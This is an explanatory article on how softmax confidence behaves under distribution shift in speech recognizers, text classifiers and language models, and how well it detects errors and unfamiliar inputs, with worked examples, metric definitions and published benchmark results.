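# Softmax Confidence Under Distribution Shift in Speech Recognition and Language Models, and What It Means for Detecting Errors

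## What is softmax confidence, and how is a detector built on it judged?

The softmax is a function that turns a list of raw scores into probabilities. Most neural networks that choose among fixed options end in a softmax, including classifiers that file emails under labels such as "complaint", speech recognizers that pick sounds, and language models that pick the next word. A model's softmax confidence is the probability that the softmax gives to the chosen option. For classifiers, researchers also call this the maximum softmax probability. It takes very little computation and appears to measure how sure the model is, so engineers use low values to flag cases for a person to check.

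Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed softmax confidence as the baseline that more sophisticated detectors should beat, and tested it on images, text and speech. Detection is hard under distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. For example, a speech recognizer trained on recordings from quiet rooms might receive a call from a railway platform, or a classifier trained on film reviews might receive a review of a kettle. Errors usually become more frequent under such shifts, so detecting them matters most in these cases.

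### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

where z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. Take three classes with logits 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3, so the first class gets 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. Raise the first logit to 6 and its exponential jumps to 403. The probability is now 0.99.

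Because the exponential grows so fast, a logit only modestly larger than the others can get a probability near 1, and Hendrycks and Gimpel trace many confident mistakes to this. Softmax also uses only the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the top probability at 0.94, so any information in their overall level is lost. Finally, the probabilities must add up to 1 over the classes the model knows, so even when an input belongs to none of them, softmax divides all the probability among them.

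### Where the softmax sits

A text classifier applies the softmax once per input. One email, one confidence.

Speech recognizers are often trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The network applies a softmax to every short frame of audio, over the possible speech sounds or letters plus an extra symbol, the blank, which marks frames that add nothing new. Merging repeated labels and deleting the blanks gives the transcript. In practice, the blank is the most probable label in nearly every frame, and each real label appears as a brief spike. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2021), in *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?*, explain this by counting the label sequences that give the correct transcript. Suppose 100 frames contain a single sound. A valid sequence has any number of blanks, including none, then at least one frame of the sound, then any number of blanks. There are 5,050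 such sequences, and the blank fills 66% of the positions in them. Training therefore first pushes an untrained network that treats all labels alike towards the blank, and as the blank becomes more probable, the push gets stronger. In a simulation with five frames and a model that ignored the audio, the blank's share of the count was 53%, but the model settled on a probability of 0.72 for it.

Averaging the top probability over all frames therefore gives a nearly worthless confidence score for speech, because it mostly measures the network's confidence in its blanks. Hendrycks and Gimpel dropped the blank's logit before taking the softmax. For example, if a frame has logits of 8 for the blank, 3 for one vowel and 2.8 for another, the top probability falls from 0.99 to 0.55 when the blank is dropped. The lower value reflects the near-tie between the two vowels.

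A language model applies the softmax once per token (a word or part of one). *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) uses the same formula for a language model as for a classifier, with the text so far as the input and the vocabulary as the classes. A ten-token answer has ten probabilities, and their product is the probability of the whole answer. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36, so length alone lowers the product. Getting one confidence score for a sentence requires choosing how to combine the token probabilities, and this choice affects which sentences look doubtful.

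### Wrong, unfamiliar or overconfident

Suppose a classifier has learned to tell praise from complaint using only film reviews. It now reads three film reviews and three kettle reviews. The figures in this example are invented.

| Review | Subject | Softmax confidence | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | film | 0.99 | right |
| B | kettle | 0.98 | right |
| C | kettle | 0.97 | right |
| D | film | 0.96 | right |
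| E | film | 0.95 | wrong |
| F | kettle | 0.94 | wrong |

Error detection means using a score to separate wrong outputs from correct ones. Here, a confidence cut-off between 0.95 and 0.96 catches both mistakes and no correct answers. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means using a score to separate inputs unlike the training data from inputs like it, whether or not the model gets them right. Confidence is close to useless for this here, since the kettles rank second, third and last. A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The kettle-and-film classifier is badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.965 but only four right answers in six.

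A classifier can also be well calibrated but unable to detect errors. If it gave each of these six answers a confidence of two thirds, it would be perfectly calibrated on them, but its scores would not separate the right answers from the wrong ones. For this reason, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) treats ranking and calibration as independent requirements.

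They also object that OOD researchers often say they want to catch a classifier's failures, but then test whether their score catches unfamiliar inputs. Their example is a classifier of apes and bears that sees an ape of a breed missing from its training set. Even if it correctly answers "ape", an OOD test counts the picture as one to reject. This mismatch does less harm when the input belongs to no known class, because every answer is then wrong. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes OOD detection in multi-class problems this way, as the rejection of inputs that the model should not label at all. But the objection holds for shifts where the input still has a correct answer, such as a kettle review that expresses praise or complaint, or a sentence spoken on a railway platform. *Failure Detection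 in Medical Image Classification* (2022) adds some evidence from medical images, where methods known to improve OOD detection or calibration were not necessarily better at finding errors on familiar inputs.

A speech transcript can be slightly wrong, so a detector needs a definition of an error. The usual measure is the word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. If the reference has ten words and the transcript gets one wrong and leaves one out, the WER is 20%. An error detector for speech therefore has to judge each word, predict the WER of a whole utterance, or count any imperfect transcript as an error.

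### How to score a detector

A detector gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold, which its user must choose. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) avoids this choice by covering all thresholds. The curve plots the share of errors that the detector flags against the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive case (here, an error) scores higher than a random negative one. The table above has eight pairs of one wrong and one right answer. With 1 minus confidence as the score, the wrong answer scores higher in all eight, so the AUROC for errors is 100%. For kettles against films, five of nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

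Speech researchers often report the equal error rate (EER) instead. As a detector flags more words, its false alarm rate rises and its miss rate falls. The EER is their shared value at the threshold where they are equal. For example, if a threshold flags 20% of the correct words and misses 20% of the wrong ones, the EER is 20%. Lower is better, and guessing again gives 50%.

Unlike the previous two numbers, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) can change merely because errors become rarer. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the detector flags. Suppose four answers, ordered from most to least suspicious, are wrong, right, wrong, right. Precision is 1/1 at the first error and 2/3 at the second, and the average of these, the usual approximation to the area, is 83%. If each right answer is replaced with ten right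 answers at the same place in the order, the wrong answer still ranks as more suspicious in three quarters of the pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is still 75%. But precision at the second error is now 2/12, so the AUPR falls to 58% even though the ranking is no worse.

A guessing detector has an AUPR equal to the share of positive cases, which is 50% in the first list and 9% in the second, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without that share. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's image tests, 5% of answers were wrong, and the detector had an AUROC of 93% and an AUPR of 43%. In another, 21% were wrong, and the AUROC was lower, at 87%, but the AUPR was higher, at 62%. The share also depends on which class counts as positive. If correct answers are the positive class and a model is right 95% of the time, even a guessing detector has an AUPR of 95%. Since a shift usually raises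 the error rate, the AUPR for errors can go up after a shift while the detector gets worse.

For calibration the common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

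where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. If 60 answers average 0.95 and 80% of them are right, while 40 answers average 0.65 and 60% are right, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 11%. In the table of reviews all six answers fall in the top bin and the ECE is 30%, next to an AUROC of 100%. The figure depends somewhat on how many bins one draws.

All the ranking measures can give misleading comparisons when the detectors use different classifiers. Jaeger and colleagues point out that many methods change how the classifier is trained, which also changes the errors there are to detect. A method can therefore get a higher AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added mistakes are easy to spot. They prefer to measure selective prediction, in which the model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise. Their metric averages, over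 all possible thresholds, the error rate among the answers given, so added mistakes count against a method even if it detects them easily.

### Temperature

The simplest fix for bad calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.94 to 0.74. The order of the classes within an input stays the same, so the model's answer does not change. Guo and colleagues choose the T that makes the correct labels of a held-out validation set most probable. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, this cut the ECE of one large network from 16.5% to 1.3%. On a collection of newsgroup posts, the ECE fell less, from 8.0% to 4.1%.

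This does not necessarily help to find errors, because error detection depends on how the inputs are ordered by confidence. With two classes, a temperature cannot change that order. The confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the difference between the larger and smaller logits, so an input with a larger difference has higher confidence at every T. With three or more classes, the order can change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with logits (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so the second input now ranks higher. Raising the temperature increases the probability of every other class relative to the top class. The first input has two classes that are each one logit behind the top, so its confidence falls a lot. The second input's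 confidence falls less because its top two classes were already nearly tied, and raising the temperature barely changes the ratio between them.

The same paper claims that this affects only a vanishingly small set of inputs, but its argument covers only pairs with exactly equal confidence at the chosen temperature. Pairs whose order reversed before the temperature reached that value stay reversed, and their number has to be measured. For this reason, *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports its selective-prediction results with and without temperature scaling.

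Cruder operations on the scores can do more damage. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with one of a few fixed values, lowered the AUROC, as expected when many inputs end up tied. Rounding has the same effect. If the top logit leads by 20, the softmax leaves about two billionths of the probability for the rest, and 32-bit arithmetic stores the confidence as exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues measured the AUROC for detecting one very accurate image classifier's errors as 95% in 64-bit arithmetic and 86% in 32-bit.

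People also set a language model's temperature by hand to make its text more or less varied. Software applies the temperature to each token separately, and Mattei and Loureiro show that this is not the same as applying it to the probability of the whole answer.

### Why a threshold does not travel

To use a detector, someone has to choose a confidence threshold, usually by finding one that meets a practical requirement on labelled validation data, such as at most 5% of accepted answers being wrong. The scores do not need to be calibrated for this, but the validation data must resemble the data the detector will be used on. Guo and colleagues state the same assumption for fitting a temperature.

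Suppose that 100 of 1,000 validation answers are wrong, and that a cut-off of 0.9 accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The detector then accepts 810 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so 4.7% of the accepted answers are errors, which meets the demand. Now suppose the data shift so that 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong, but the detector is exactly as good as before, with the same AUROC and the same 90% and 40% acceptance rates. It now accepts 540 right answers and 160 wrong ones, so 23% of the accepted answers are errors.

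Jaeger and colleagues tested such a guarantee on photographs. They set thresholds on validation data so that the error rate among accepted answers would stay below 15%. The guarantee held on test images of the same kind but failed as they corrupted the images more heavily. Their score came from an extra network trained to predict whether the classifier was right, so the dependence on validation data is not unique to softmax confidence.

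A distribution shift can also change the confidence scores. If every score drops by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but the old cut-off rejects many correct answers. A few labelled examples from the new data are enough to reset the cut-off. If the scores of wrong answers rise into the range of the correct ones, the AUROC also falls, and no cut-off on the same score will separate the two groups.

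## Did text and speech models behave like image models in the first comparison?

Text models behaved much like image models when softmax confidence was used to find errors, but the results were less consistent for finding unfamiliar inputs. There, softmax confidence worked as well on some texts as on photographs, but barely better than guessing on others. In speech, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested only unfamiliar inputs, and the result depended on which of their two networks they used.

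They used nearly the same procedure throughout. They trained a model, ran it on test data and recorded the softmax confidence of its outputs. They used that confidence to detect errors and OOD data, without training a separate detector. To test error detection, they compared the confidence of right and wrong answers within the ordinary test set, so these results involve no distribution shift. To test OOD detection, they compared confidence on the ordinary test set with confidence on data from another source.

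### Errors on familiar data

The image models were a small three-layer network that classified handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and much deeper networks that classified small colour photographs into 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

Most of the text models were simpler. Hendrycks and Gimpel classified IMDB film reviews as favourable or unfavourable by representing each word as 50 numbers, averaging these over the review and applying a linear classifier to the average. Their classifier for newsgroup posts was also linear. Their classifiers for Reuters news stories used the words in a story but not their order. The most elaborate text model was a recurrent network that read sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* in both directions and labelled each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. A simpler model, trained on only 1,000 tweets, labelled parts of speech on Twitter.

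| Task | Field | Share of answers wrong | AUROC for errors | Mean confidence of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | images | 1.7% | 97% | 86% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | images | 5.0% | 93% | 80% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | images | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | text | 11.9% | 82% | 74% |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | text | 7.3% | 89% | 53% |
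| Reuters stories, 6 subjects | text | 2.5% | 89% | 77% |
| Reuters stories, 40 subjects | text | 7.6% | 91% | 62% |
| Tagging newswire | text | 3.7% | 96% | 71% |
| Tagging tweets | text | 12.6% | 89% | 69% |

The AUROCs for text, from 82% to 96%, largely overlap with those for images, from 87% to 97%. Among the image models, confidence separated correct predictions from errors better when the classifier was more accurate. The text models follow this pattern less closely. The Reuters classifier with six subjects made a third as many mistakes as the one with 40, but its AUROC was slightly lower.

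Film reviews had the lowest AUROC. A classifier that averages the words in a review cannot distinguish one that lists a film's merits and then dismisses it from one that lists its faults and then recommends it, so it may be highly confident in some of its mistakes. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments did not include a second review classifier that used word order.

A perfectly calibrated classifier can have high average confidence on its wrong answers, which is what the last column shows. If it gave every digit a confidence of 98% and was right 98% of the time, its wrong answers would also average 98%. The 86% average for wrongly classified digits therefore doesn't establish Hendrycks and Gimpel's claim that softmax confidence is misleading when taken alone. Their experiment with random noise is better evidence, because the digit classifier's average confidence was still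 91% when the noise contained no digit.

### Unfamiliar images and texts

Hendrycks and Gimpel used pictures from other data sets and random noise as unfamiliar images. They chose unfamiliar text in two ways. With newsgroup posts and news stories, they left some subjects out of training and then tested on them, so none of the labels the classifier could choose was right. With reviews and part-of-speech tagging, they changed the source of the text, but the old labels still applied, since tweets, for example, still contain nouns.

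| Trained on | Unfamiliar input | Field | AUROC for unfamiliar input | Mean confidence on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | images | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | random noise | images | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | images | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | random noise | images | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST digits | letters in printed typefaces | images | 85% | 92% |
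| IMDB reviews | product reviews | text | 95% | 62% |
| IMDB reviews | snippets by professional film critics | text | 94% | 63% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | text | 75% | 65% |
| 6 Reuters subjects | 2 other subjects | text | 92% | 72% |
| 40 Reuters subjects | 12 other subjects | text | 95% | 47% |
| Newswire tagger | tweets | text | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire tagger | weblogs | text | 61% | 93% |

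The range for text is much wider than for images, and it does not match how unfamiliar the text would look to a person. Product reviews were easy to detect for a classifier that had seen only film reviews. The critics' snippets were almost as easy to detect even though they were also about films, so something other than subject, perhaps length or style, must have lowered the classifier's confidence in them. The classifier was also less confident about both kinds of unfamiliar review than about its own mistakes on IMDB, for which its confidence averaged 74%.

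The newswire tagger, by contrast, was more confident on unfamiliar text than on its own newswire mistakes. Its confidence averaged 71% on those mistakes, 81% on tweets and 93% on weblogs. A tagger judges one word at a time, and most words in a weblog are ordinary words used in ordinary ways, so a detector that looks at each word separately has little evidence that the text is different. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close to the training data. With newswire words as the positive cases, the AUPR was 88%, which would have disguised the failure because guessing would have scored 86%.

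Whether this was a dangerous failure depends on the tagger's error rate on weblogs, which they do not report and an OOD test does not measure. If the tagger labeled about 93% of the words correctly, its confidence was justified and there was little to warn anyone about, but if it labeled only 80% correctly, it was badly overconfident.

### Noisy speech and the blank

The speech experiments used TIMIT, a set of recorded English sentences with transcripts of the individual speech sounds. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a recurrent network on it with CTC, a method that adds a blank symbol to the possible sounds. They mixed the test recordings with eight kinds of realistic background noise, such as a car, a street and a restaurant, keeping the speech at full volume and the noise at 30%. People could still hear the speakers clearly, but the network's transcripts needed more than twice as many edits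 to correct.

Softmax confidence separated noisy recordings from clean ones with an AUROC of 98% to 100% for every kind of noise. For recordings of Chinese, the AUROC was 85%.

These results depend on removing the blank's logit before the softmax, because the blank would otherwise hide most of the noise's effect. For example, if the blank has a probability of 0.99 in 90 of 100 frames and noise lowers the confidence in the other ten from 0.9 to 0.6, the average confidence falls only from 0.98 to 0.95. Hendrycks and Gimpel do not report an AUROC with the blank left in, so the size of the improvement from removing it is unknown.

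Average confidence was higher on Chinese speech (64%) than on any of the noisy English (52% to 60%). This is odd if one expects low confidence on unfamiliar input, because Chinese should be at least as unfamiliar as English with car noise to a network trained only on English. One plausible reason is that clean Chinese speech contains many sounds similar to English ones, which the network can match with few close alternatives.

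### When noise causes few extra errors

Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a speech network without CTC or a blank. It classified the speech sound in the middle frame of 11 consecutive frames of TIMIT audio. This time, adding noise from the same collection at the same volume barely affected accuracy. The network misclassified 29.69% of frames in the ordinary test set and 30.43%, on average, in the distorted recordings.

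Detection became much harder. The AUROC of softmax confidence was 68% for restaurant noise, 70% for car noise and 75% for airport noise, but 94% for babble (many people talking at once). The average over the eight noises and Chinese speech was 80%.

So the same kinds of noise were easy to detect with a recognizer that they disrupted, but hard to detect with a classifier that still worked well despite them. This fits how the softmax works. An unfamiliar input lowers confidence only if it narrows the top option's lead, so confidence depends more on how close the options' scores are than on how unfamiliar the input is. The inputs that produce close scores need not be the ones a person would find difficult. The CIFAR-100 classifier was more confident about random noise than about photographs of real scenes, presumably because the noise happened to favour one class.

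The two speech networks, however, differ in design and task as well as in how much the noise affected them, so they are not a controlled comparison. Hendrycks and Gimpel also give only the average error rate across the kinds of noise, so readers can't tell whether babble, the easiest noise to detect, also caused the most mistakes.

### The abnormality module

Hendrycks and Gimpel built a detector, which they called an abnormality module, to catch unfamiliar inputs that do not confuse the classifier. They added a decoder, a set of layers that reconstructs the input from the classifier's internal features, and trained it together with the classifier on ordinary speech. They then froze both and trained the module to tell clean recordings from noisy ones, partly from the squared differences between each input and its reconstruction. If the network has learned to reconstruct only clean speech,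 noisy recordings should produce larger differences.

The module was trained on artificial white, pink and brown noise, which differ in their balance of high and low frequencies, and the realistic noises were kept for the test. Its AUROC was between 95% and 100% for every noise and 90% for Chinese. The average was 97%, compared with 80% for softmax confidence. On handwritten digits, a similar module trained on blurred, rotated and noisy digits raised the average from 93% to 100%.

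The module had an advantage over softmax confidence because it was trained on examples of abnormal input. But the test noises differed from the training noises, so the module had not just memorised them.

The classifier still got about 70% of frames right on the distorted speech, nearly the same as on clean speech. Using the module to reject noisy recordings would therefore throw away hundreds of correct answers for every few extra errors avoided. Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that recognising unfamiliar input can be important even when the network still classifies it well, which is reasonable if, for example, an engineer wants to know that a microphone has been moved. They did not test whether the module finds errors.

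The first comparison did not test whether softmax confidence can detect speech models' errors. The stated reason was that a transcript is not simply right or wrong, but can be any number of edits away from the reference. That is true of the CTC recognizer's output. But each of the frame classifier's answers was either right or wrong, and about 30% were wrong, so it could have been tested in the same way as the image classifiers. As a result, the comparison covers errors and unfamiliar inputs for images and text, but only unfamiliar inputs for speech.

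### Softmax confidence on current image benchmarks

Image researchers still use softmax confidence as a baseline, now on harder tests than those of 2016, such as the widely used OpenOOD collection. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenOOD's published AUROCs for softmax confidence: 90% for a CIFAR-10 classifier, 79% for CIFAR-100 and 82% for ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10 figure is lower than the 95% and 97% of 2016, probably in part because the unfamiliar pictures now include objects from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training data than scenes or noise do.

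More sophisticated detectors do only slightly better. Over four benchmarks, softmax confidence averages 84.4%, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images averages 86.2%, and Park and colleagues' best method averages 87.9%. That method needs unfamiliar validation images to choose one of its settings, and when they chose it without such images, the average fell to about 86%. The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards, but this helps little when the unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones. On a benchmark of this kind in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), softmax confidence averages 80.3% and the energy score 80.9%.

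Softmax confidence does worse still on images that people have confused with the known classes. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that carry an official label but belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labeled "electric ray". Across eight classifiers, the AUROC of softmax confidence was between 72% and 76%, about the same as for the held-out newsgroups in 2016. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the images from known classes, it also accepted 71% to 86% of those from outside them. The best combination of these classifiers with 21 detectors still accepted 64%.

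Softmax confidence remains hard to beat for finding errors. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested it on ImageNet classifiers with blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs, unusually difficult natural photographs, and artistic renditions of the same classes. Its average AUROC for detecting errors was between 83% and 85% on the three classifiers in their main comparison. Every detector that did not use softmax probabilities did worse on all three, and on one of them, distance to the nearest training images was no better than guessing. Shin and Kim's own method, which combines softmax confidence with a distance measure, raised the AUROC by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-100, however, a detector based on the distance to the boundary between classes beat softmax confidence by about one point.

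*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) offers evidence for why softmax confidence can be strong at finding errors but mediocre at finding unfamiliar images. The study tested 56 versions of the same ImageNet network, trained in different ways. Softmax confidence separated familiar images that the network classified correctly from unfamiliar ones with an average AUROC of 91%, but this fell to 68% for familiar images that the network misclassified. The 2016 results for the two speech networks suggested the same pattern. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics of the network's internal activity, had an AUROC of 90% in both cases, but only 50%, the same as guessing, at separating the network's right answers from its wrong ones.

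## Why can a text classifier stay confident on unfamiliar text?

A text classifier can stay confident on unfamiliar text because the softmax only compares the labels. If the unfamiliar part of a text favours no label over the rest, it doesn't change the probabilities. The film reviews used to train a classifier to tell praise from complaint may never mention a kettle, but the word "beautiful" in "a beautiful kettle" is still good evidence of praise.

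Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, turned this intuition into a short derivation and tested it on 14 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data sets. They distinguish background shift, which changes features that do not bear on the label, such as topic, genre or style, from semantic shift, which changes the features that determine the label, for example when texts come from classes that were missing in training. According to the derivation, an ideal classifier's confidence does not change under a background shift.

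### How the background cancels out

Arora and colleagues split a text x into semantic features s and background features b. In a film review, s might include "best" and "beautifully", and b might include "film" and "actor". They assume that s and b are independent, and that b is independent of the label y, so that favourable and unfavourable reviews mention actors equally often.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given the text is proportional to the probability of the text given the label, times how common the label is:

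p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)

If the two sets of features are independent within each class, the first factor splits in two:

p(y | x) ∝ p(b | y) p(s | y) p(y)

Since the background does not depend on the label, p(b | y) is the same number for every label. It cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, which leaves:

p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) p(y)

Suppose favourable and unfavourable reviews are equally common, "beautiful" appears in 8% of favourable reviews and 1% of unfavourable ones, and "film" appears in 20% of both. A review containing both words is favourable with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.01), or 0.89, because the 20% cancels. Replacing "film" with "kettle", which appears in 0.01% of reviews of either kind, makes the combination of words 2,000 times rarer but leaves the probability at 0.89. A detector that estimates p(x), the probability of the text itself, would catch this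 change.

Arora and colleagues checked the argument on artificial data with 200 numerical features, for which they could calculate the ideal classifier exactly. That classifier gives every background feature a weight of zero, so its confidence got no better at detecting a background shift as the shift grew. When they changed the semantic features, confidence generally detected the shift better than the estimate of p(x) did.

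### Where real text breaks the assumptions

The derivation uses the true probabilities, which a trained network only approximates. Its training on film reviews didn't determine how the word "kettle" should affect the logits, so the word may shift them in either direction.

A word that is background in one collection can carry information about the label in another. If most of the horror films in a collection got bad reviews, "zombie" is evidence of a bad review there, so it counts as a semantic feature by the definition above.

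Finally, a word's meaning can depend on the background, such as the subject of a review. "Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a kettle. Even if the word is independent of the subject, and the subject is independent of the label, what the reviewer meant still depends on both together. This breaks the step that splits p(x | y) in two, because that step requires the word and the subject to be independent within each class. The two assumptions that Arora and colleagues state don't guarantee this. They acknowledge that the clean split is a simplification and that both kinds of shift often happen at once.

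### Softmax confidence against perplexity

For the test on real text, they took RoBERTa, a transformer (the kind of network behind most current language models) already trained on large amounts of general text, and trained it further on each labelled data set. They compared its softmax confidence with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so if every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. To compute it, they trained the language model GPT-2 further on the same familiar texts.

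The averaging matters because length alone lowers the probability of a whole text, and IMDB reviews are much longer than those in SST-2, another set of film reviews, where each text is only one or two sentences. When Arora and colleagues used the probability of the entire text instead, with IMDB as the familiar data, the AUROC for detecting SST-2 was close to 0.

Softmax confidence had a higher AUROC than perplexity in both of the semantic shifts tested. When a classifier trained on the five most common subjects in a collection of news stories was given stories on 36 other subjects, softmax confidence detected the unfamiliar stories with an AUROC of 78.9%, against 60.2% for perplexity. On Wikipedia articles, with four classes in training and ten left out, the figures were 88.8% and 75.4%. However, perplexity raised fewer false alarms on Wikipedia when the threshold was set to catch 95% of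 the unfamiliar articles.

The other 12 pairs were background shifts. Half involved reviews, including Yelp reviews of businesses. The rest involved natural language inference, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. SNLI, MNLI and RTE are collections of such sentence pairs from different sources. The table lists the shifts by their effect on accuracy, in percentage points.

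| Trained on | Unfamiliar input | Change in accuracy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | SNLI | +6.9 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| RTE | MNLI | +2.2 | 55.5% | 81.4% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | +0.6 | 57.5% | 98.7% |
| IMDB | Yelp | −0.1 | 67.1% | 77.9% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | −1.8 | 66.2% | 97.9% |
| MNLI | SNLI | −4.4 | 56.1% | 75.7% |
| Yelp | IMDB | −5.0 | 61.8% | 86.6% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | −6.3 | 82.6% | 96.9% |
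| MNLI | RTE | −8.3 | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | −9.3 | 85.9% | 98.9% |
| SNLI | MNLI | −12.2 | 75.6% | 96.7% |
| SNLI | RTE | −22.6 | 78.7% | 94.6% |

Perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 cases, as the derivation predicts. But softmax confidence did not stay at the 50% expected of an ideal classifier under a pure background shift. After training on IMDB, a larger version of RoBERTa detected Yelp reviews much better than the smaller one and nearly matched the language model. Arora and colleagues suspect that the larger version had learned some background features.

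### Confident and still right

High confidence is a problem for error detection only when the answers are wrong. The classifier trained on RTE was right on 75.1% of RTE pairs and 82.0% of SNLI pairs. Its AUROC of 45.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing, means it tended to be more confident on the unfamiliar SNLI pairs. A useful confidence score should be higher on those pairs, since the classifier was also more accurate on them.

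The whole table fits this reading, since confidence mostly fell where the answers got worse. In the five shifts that lowered accuracy by more than six points, the AUROC of softmax confidence was between 76% and 86%. In the other seven, it never exceeded 67%. However, these are averages over whole data sets, so a separate test is needed to tell whether confidence is low on the particular texts that a classifier gets wrong.

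Arora and colleagues also trained classifiers on one MNLI genre at a time, tested them on the others, and found the same tendency with these smaller shifts. A classifier trained on articles from the magazine *Slate* did better on all four other genres than on its own, and the AUROC of its confidence was between 45% and 50%. One trained on government documents scored four to six points lower on each of the other genres, with an AUROC of 57% or 58%. Perplexity distinguished the genres far better, with an AUROC of up to 93%, but using it to reject text would have discarded many correct predictions. The classifier trained on fiction, for example, still labelled 84% of telephone conversations correctly.

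Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, count a text as out-of-distribution mainly when its correct label is missing from the training set. They argue that a model can accept text from a new source if the old labels still apply. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that engineers design networks to give the same predictions when irrelevant features change, so using those predictions to detect those changes works against the design.

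Li and colleagues nevertheless present their own text result as a failure. They trained the language model BART on MNLI and set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs. Detectors based on the classifier's uncertainty then accepted more than 95% of SNLI pairs too, so they were no better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar text. But SNLI uses the same labels as MNLI, and the RoBERTa classifier trained on MNLI labelled 80% of it correctly. The detectors also accepted more than 92% of pairs from QNLI, which is harder to justify because the task there is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, not the task BART was trained on.

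### Requests outside the known intents

When none of a classifier's labels fits the text, any label it chooses is wrong, so high confidence is always a mistake. This often happens in virtual assistants, where an intent classifier assigns each request to one of the assistant's tasks, called intents, such as booking or cancelling a flight. A request that fits no intent is out of scope. Arora and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. The system should decline the request or pass it to a person or another program.

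They class this as a semantic shift, the kind on which softmax confidence did better than perplexity. But the derivation does not guarantee that confidence will drop. Suppose the assistant has three equally common intents, and the words of the voucher request have a probability of one in a billion under "book a flight" and one in a trillion under each of the other two. All three probabilities are tiny, so the request fits none of the intents well, but the softmax uses only their ratios. An ideal classifier would therefore give "book a flight" a confidence of 0.998. Confidence drops only if the request fits several intents about equally badly, and a request that mentions a flight may well fit "book a flight" best.

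Li and colleagues make the same point with the example of a cat-and-dog classifier given a picture of an aeroplane. Training only rewards the classifier for learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so it may never learn the features that set aeroplanes apart from both. They also trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs, which were not in the training data. Its internal features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats.

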